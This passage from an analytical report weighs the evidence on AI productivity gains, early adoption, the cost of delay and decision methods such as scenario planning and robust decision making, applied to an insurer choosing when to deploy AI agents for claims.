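Returns may also be weak because AI speeds up one part of a job while the other parts still limit output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) draws on data from more than 100,000 software developers and compares AI users with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores gained more new apps, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match.

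Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort at 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. In a simple model with this elasticity and equal weights for the two,

output = (½ × AI effort^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^−⅓

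If AI effort and human effort both start at 1, doubling AI effort raises output by 21% and quadrupling it raises output by 25%. Even unlimited AI effort can't raise output by more than 26% unless people also do more. A firm can therefore buy far more AI and get little more output. The percentages are only illustrative, because they assume that the two kinds of effort have equal weight.

The company that doubled its pull requests ran into a similar limit. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra code benefited customers. They did check whether developers had inflated the count, and found that the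 typical pull request had got larger and that new features and bug fixes had grown faster than routine maintenance.

An average claim takes the insurer 21 days, most of which it spends waiting for repair estimates and medical reports. If the insurer wants to pay claims faster, it should work on getting those documents sooner, which it can do without committing to any model.

### Separating an early start from a strong firm

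Early adopters often do better than other firms. Bonney and colleagues found that better-performing firms used AI more broadly, and Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was higher at more productive firms. Neither result shows that AI improved performance. Suppose 100 strong insurers grow by 8% a year and 100 weaker ones by 2%, whether or not they use AI. If 60 of the strong insurers and 20 of the weaker ones adopt early, early adopters grow by an average of 6.5% and the others by 4%. The gap of 2.5 percentage points arises only because strong insurers were more likely to adopt early.

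Comparing people with their own past removes much of this problem. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations, so a direct comparison would have credited AI with the early adopters' existing strengths. The 46% estimate avoids this, but it could still be too high if eager developers also changed how they worked when they adopted AI. Two alternative methods, which compare each adopter only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

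Random assignment is stronger still. HM Revenue and Customs used it for Copilot licences and METR used it in its developer experiments, but they randomised individuals or tasks rather than whole firms.

To learn whether starting early gives a lasting advantage, researchers would have to compare early and late adopters after both had started using AI. None of these studies makes that comparison between firms, and even a perfect estimate of what AI adds would not settle the question. The insurer could run a small version with twelve claims teams, giving AI agents to six randomly chosen teams in January and to the other six in July. If the July teams were as fast and accurate as the January teams by December, the early start would have brought six months of savings but no lasting lead. The insurer would then have less reason to worry about rivals getting ahead through earlier practice.

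### Where delay is cheap and where it is costly

The balance differs so much between tasks that the insurer shouldn't have a single start date for AI.

| Task | What improves while the insurer waits | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading closed files once | The price of model use, which is most of the cost | £50,000 a month |
| Drafting decisions on routine claims | Accuracy, perhaps; very little of the cost | Up to £360,000 a month |
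| Preparing test claims and policy records | Almost nothing | Slower choices later |
| Rebuilding the process around one supplier's agents | Models, and software for switching between them | Savings, and possibly customers |
| Dismissing adjusters | Evidence about errors and fading skills | £50,000 a year for each adjuster not needed |

An organisation loses least by delaying a one-off job whose cost is mostly model use and whose results will be worth nearly as much next year. It loses most by delaying work that recurs every day, that agents already do well and that needs a long redesign. Preparing test claims and policy records falls into neither group, but the insurer should start now because waiting won't make that work cheaper.

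Delaying AI adoption for complex injury claims may cost the insurer nothing yet. Even on ordinary claims, a 5% error rate would cancel the £30 saving, and errors on injury claims cost more than most. Delay will cost money only once the insurer's test claims show that a model's error rate is low enough for the saving to exceed the cost of errors.

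## Whether the methods improve decisions

A month spent analysing a decision costs the insurer as much as a month spent waiting, which could be £360,000 for routine claims. The methods are worth this cost only if they lead to better choices.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision method works. If Slow and Fast are the only possible futures and Fast has a 60% chance, Commit has the highest expected value, but the insurer would still have a 40% chance of losing £6 million. Researchers therefore need to compare many decisions, or measure something easier, such as how confident people feel or which option they prefer. But people can become more confident or more cautious without making better decisions, so these easier measures don't show whether a method improves decisions.

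### Scenarios compared with forecasts

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Participants used software that encouraged them to explore many strategies and presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the strategies similarly, but the scenario group chose robust ones significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

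The researchers had also expected scenarios to help people design new options, according to Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, an earlier description of the project. They planned to leave the most successful strategy off the starting list and measure how often people found it. They defined success as meeting the participants' objectives across a wide range of expectations, which is close to the definition of a robust option. The experiment therefore supports the claim that scenarios lead people to robust options, but not the claim that those options are better. For example, an insurer that thought hard about Slow might choose Stage even when Fast was likely enough to justify Commit.

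More accurate forecasts do not guarantee better decisions. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) used classic fisheries problems to show that managers who pick the model with the best forecasting scores can end up with worse results. An insurer could make a similar mistake by choosing the forecaster who best predicts benchmark scores when its decision depends on how often AI agents misread injury claims.

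### What scenario workshops change

Earlier experiments, all with students, conflict on whether scenarios raise or lower confidence. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes one in which business students gave wider forecast ranges after using scenarios, and another in which psychology students became more confident. In a third, scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same problem is worded differently. Students in that experiment also rated their own decisions as better, but those ratings measure satisfaction.

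Phadnis and colleagues instead ran three workshops with experts on real American transport investments. Each expert judged the investments before the workshop, after a morning spent on one scenario, and after seeing all the scenarios. At an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgments between the first and last rounds, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. The share of choices going to the least flexible option, funding specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share going to a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. The study had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Flexibility also has drawbacks, and the study did not follow the investments to see whether the benefits outweighed them.

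Showing people only one scenario can be risky. The researchers randomly assigned experts to scenarios, and those who changed their minds usually moved towards investments that suited their scenario. If the insurer's head of technology presented only the Fast scenario to the board, the directors might well favour Commit for the same reason.

Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) found in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* that people at four companies shifted towards more intuitive decision-making after scenario planning. This shift could help experienced adjusters but mislead managers who have never worked with an AI agent.

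### Teaching people to test their ideas

The best evidence on results comes from start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials with 759 firms. All the founders learned the same business tools and ways of gathering evidence. The trainers taught half of them to use these tools as a scientist might, by stating a theory of why the business should work, deriving hypotheses from it, testing them and revising the theory. The other half could use the tools however they liked.

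| Trial | Firms | Rise in share of firms closing their project, percentage points | Extra revenue per firm, € |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 | 10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 | 1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 | 3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 | 12,228 |
| **All four** | **759** | **9.8** | **6,999** |

Founders with the scientific training were more likely to close their projects, and closed them about 2.7 weeks earlier. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a benefit because it frees people to work on better ideas. Nobody can observe what the closed projects would have earned. But the trained group made more money on average even though more of its firms had closed, which suggests that the founders were not mainly giving up on good ideas.

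The revenue result is less secure. It is statistically significant at the 5% level in the combined data, but Turin is the only individual trial where it is significant. Many firms earned nothing and one earned nearly €1.5 million, so a few successes could strongly affect the average. The Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, lists the cost of the training as not available, so it is unclear whether the extra revenue covered that cost.

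In the first trial, in 2016, trained founders made radical changes to their product or target customers more often. That finding did not replicate. The combined data show no clear effect on the number of changes, but trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. This pattern emerged only in the larger sample, so it needs to be tested on new data.

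For the insurer, the rise in closures matters most, because Stage limits its losses only if someone ends a failing pilot. The head of claims could write, "Agents will save time because adjusters spend most of each claim reading," and then time the reading. If reading took only ten minutes of a three-hour job, the insurer would have a reason to stop, however enthusiastic anyone was about the pilot.

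### A trial on adopting AI

The study closest to the insurer's problem is *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a field experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups. Every firm received access to frontier models, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

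Compared with the control group, the firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm may have gained much less than the average.

This trial tested a wider search for uses of AI, not any of the five approaches to choosing between plans. Its results still show a weakness in the insurer's table, which compares three ways of having agents draft claims decisions but leaves out other tasks the agents could do. Claims spend most of their time waiting for documents, so agents that chase repair estimates might be worth more than any option in the table.

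Other trials examine AI as an aid to strategy. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment in which 976 managers worked on a strategic problem with a specialised AI system, a general one or no AI. The experiment measured the quality of the managers' theories and their confidence, but not business results. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a register of economics experiments, measures whether managers' decisions about acquisitions match known outcomes and, separately, how confident the managers are. An insurer that tests its own methods should also measure the accuracy of decisions separately from confidence in them.

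### How far the answer depends on the method

Different versions of robust decision making can recommend different plans. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three versions on the standard problem of a town polluting a lake. The first searches for plans that do well in a single reference scenario, the second repeats the search in five scenarios, and the third scores every candidate plan across 50 scenarios at once.

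The researchers then tested all the resulting plans in the same 10,000 scenarios and counted how often each plan met a minimum standard on each of four objectives. They discarded any plan if another did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The table shows how many plans remained for each of three kinds of pollution policy.

| Search method | Fixed schedule | Rule applied every ten years | Rule applied every year |
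|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One scenario | 1 of 90 | 2 of 48 | 6 of 110 |
| Five scenarios, one at a time | 25 of 291 | 26 of 113 | 58 of 209 |
| 50 scenarios at once | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 22 of 22 |

Searching under one scenario would have given a town 90 fixed schedules, but better ones existed for 89 of them. The schedules did do well in the scenario they were designed for, scoring 0.28 on a combined measure of performance, against 0.05 for those from the 50-scenario search. Some of that gap may arise because the measure tends to favour larger sets of plans. The 50-scenario search also needs more computing, with 15 million evaluations per run compared with 500,000 for one scenario. Bartholomew and Kwakkel regard the five-scenario version as a pragmatic compromise.

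The insurer has only three plans, so it doesn't need a search algorithm, but it faces the same trade-off when it chooses between Stage and Commit. The comparison also covers only how well each method finds robust plans, not how much robustness is worth to a town or an insurer.

### Judging the methods as rules of thumb

Critics complain that methods for deep uncertainty have no foundation in decision theory. Savage derived expected utility from rules of consistency, whereas the recommendation from minimax regret can change when someone adds a plan that nobody would choose. Thorstad argues in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* that these critics apply the wrong standard.

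The argument relies on a distinction between what makes a choice right and how people should choose. Even if the right choice is always the one with the highest expected utility, it does not follow that people should always calculate expected utilities. In Thorstad's example, a parent who acts out of love usually does more good than one who calculates, because calculating would breed coldness and distrust.

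Thorstad sees robust decision making, scenario planning and similar methods as heuristics, or rules of thumb. As with other heuristics, people who use them ignore some information and draw only some of the possible conclusions. The methods also guide the whole process, including which futures to consider and when to look for new options, while traditional decision theory focuses on the final choice. They suit institutions, which have the resources for modelling, decide in groups and often have a lot at stake.

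On this view, an insurer should weigh the problem with minimax regret against its benefits. It can tolerate a rule that occasionally gives an odd answer if the rule usually leads to good choices at a reasonable cost. Thorstad thinks these methods often do. A probability model detailed enough to match them would be very expensive, and a complex model fitted to sparse data can predict worse than a simple one.

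However, a rule of thumb must be judged by its results, and Thorstad argues that the results are good but does not measure them. Judging a single choice by expected utility requires probabilities, which people lack under deep uncertainty. A long record of outcomes could replace those probabilities, but a city that builds one flood barrier in a century will never have such a record.

The alternative to these methods can also be a simple calculation, such as the insurer's break-even calculation, which took three lines. Thorstad acknowledges that methods for deep uncertainty take considerable time and resources, so they should have to outperform rough calculations like this one as well as elaborate ones. The answer to the critics therefore removes a theoretical objection but doesn't establish whether the methods improve decisions in practice.

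### What the methods cost and why few people use them

The table gives rough guesses for the insurer, except for the pre-mortem's hour and the nine months of its staged plan.

| Method | Time | Skill | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | An afternoon, given forecasts | Arithmetic | Probabilities and payoffs |
| Robust decision making, spreadsheet | One or two weeks | Spreadsheets | A range for each uncertain factor |
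| Robust decision making, simulation | Several months | Modelling and coding | Ranges, and how the factors interact |
| Real options | A few days | Some financial mathematics | Upgrade capture and the value of a pilot's lessons |
| Staged adoption | Nine months before wider use | Sampling and auditing | Measured errors and savings |
| Pre-mortem | An hour | Running a meeting | Staff experience |

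Scenario workshops require little mathematics but a lot of people. Phadnis and colleagues used 10 to 15 experts for each of three or four scenarios, so a full workshop could involve 30 to 60 people for a day. Training in hypothesis testing takes longer. Founders in the first Milan trial attended ten sessions, according to *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*.

Decision makers have been slow to take up the more technical methods. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, attribute this partly to scattered guidance and the lack of a catalogue, and set out to provide one. They list 16 software tools and 28 guides, games and other resources. Thirteen of the tools work in any field, and none needs advanced coding, though most require some coding. Only five of the resources give in-depth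 technical guidance, and many of the examples concern water. An insurer could find the software but would struggle to find a worked example similar to its own decision.

Schlumberger and colleagues gathered their list mainly from members of the field's own professional society, so it includes little about people who considered the methods and rejected them. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* describes problems that a catalogue would not fix. Even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of key people or have no place in the organisation's routines. For example, if the insurer sets its budget in October, an excellent analysis that arrives in December will probably have no effect.

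### From reservoirs and start-ups to AI

The insurer has good reason to prefer the spreadsheet to the simulation. A six-month study would take up a sixth of its three-year plan and could cost it nearly £2.2 million in lost savings from routine claims. Water planners often decide for 30 years or more, so the same study would take up at most a sixtieth of their plan. They can also simulate a river basin, whereas the insurer has no comparable model of how adjusters behave once AI agents draft their decisions.

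Deciding often also has advantages. When a supplier releases a new model, the insurer can reuse its spreadsheet and change only the error rates and prices, so the second analysis might take a day. The insurer also finds out within months whether its expectations were right.

The start-up results may apply less well to the insurer, because founders can close their own projects, while the insurer's project manager may have to persuade a director and protect their own career. The London trial is the most relevant because it included more established small firms. Its effect on closures was close to the overall figure. The revenue gains are a poor guide for an insurer that already has thousands of customers.

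The insurer could run its own trial by requiring written hypotheses and exit rules for a random half of its AI projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in closures as large as the one Camuffo and colleagues found, it would need about 720 projects, which would take 18 years at 40 a year. A more sensitive measure would be the gap between the saving each project's managers expected and the saving it delivered. About 126 projects, or just over three years' worth, would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in that measure. The managers' habits would probably be much the same by then, even though the models would have changed several times.
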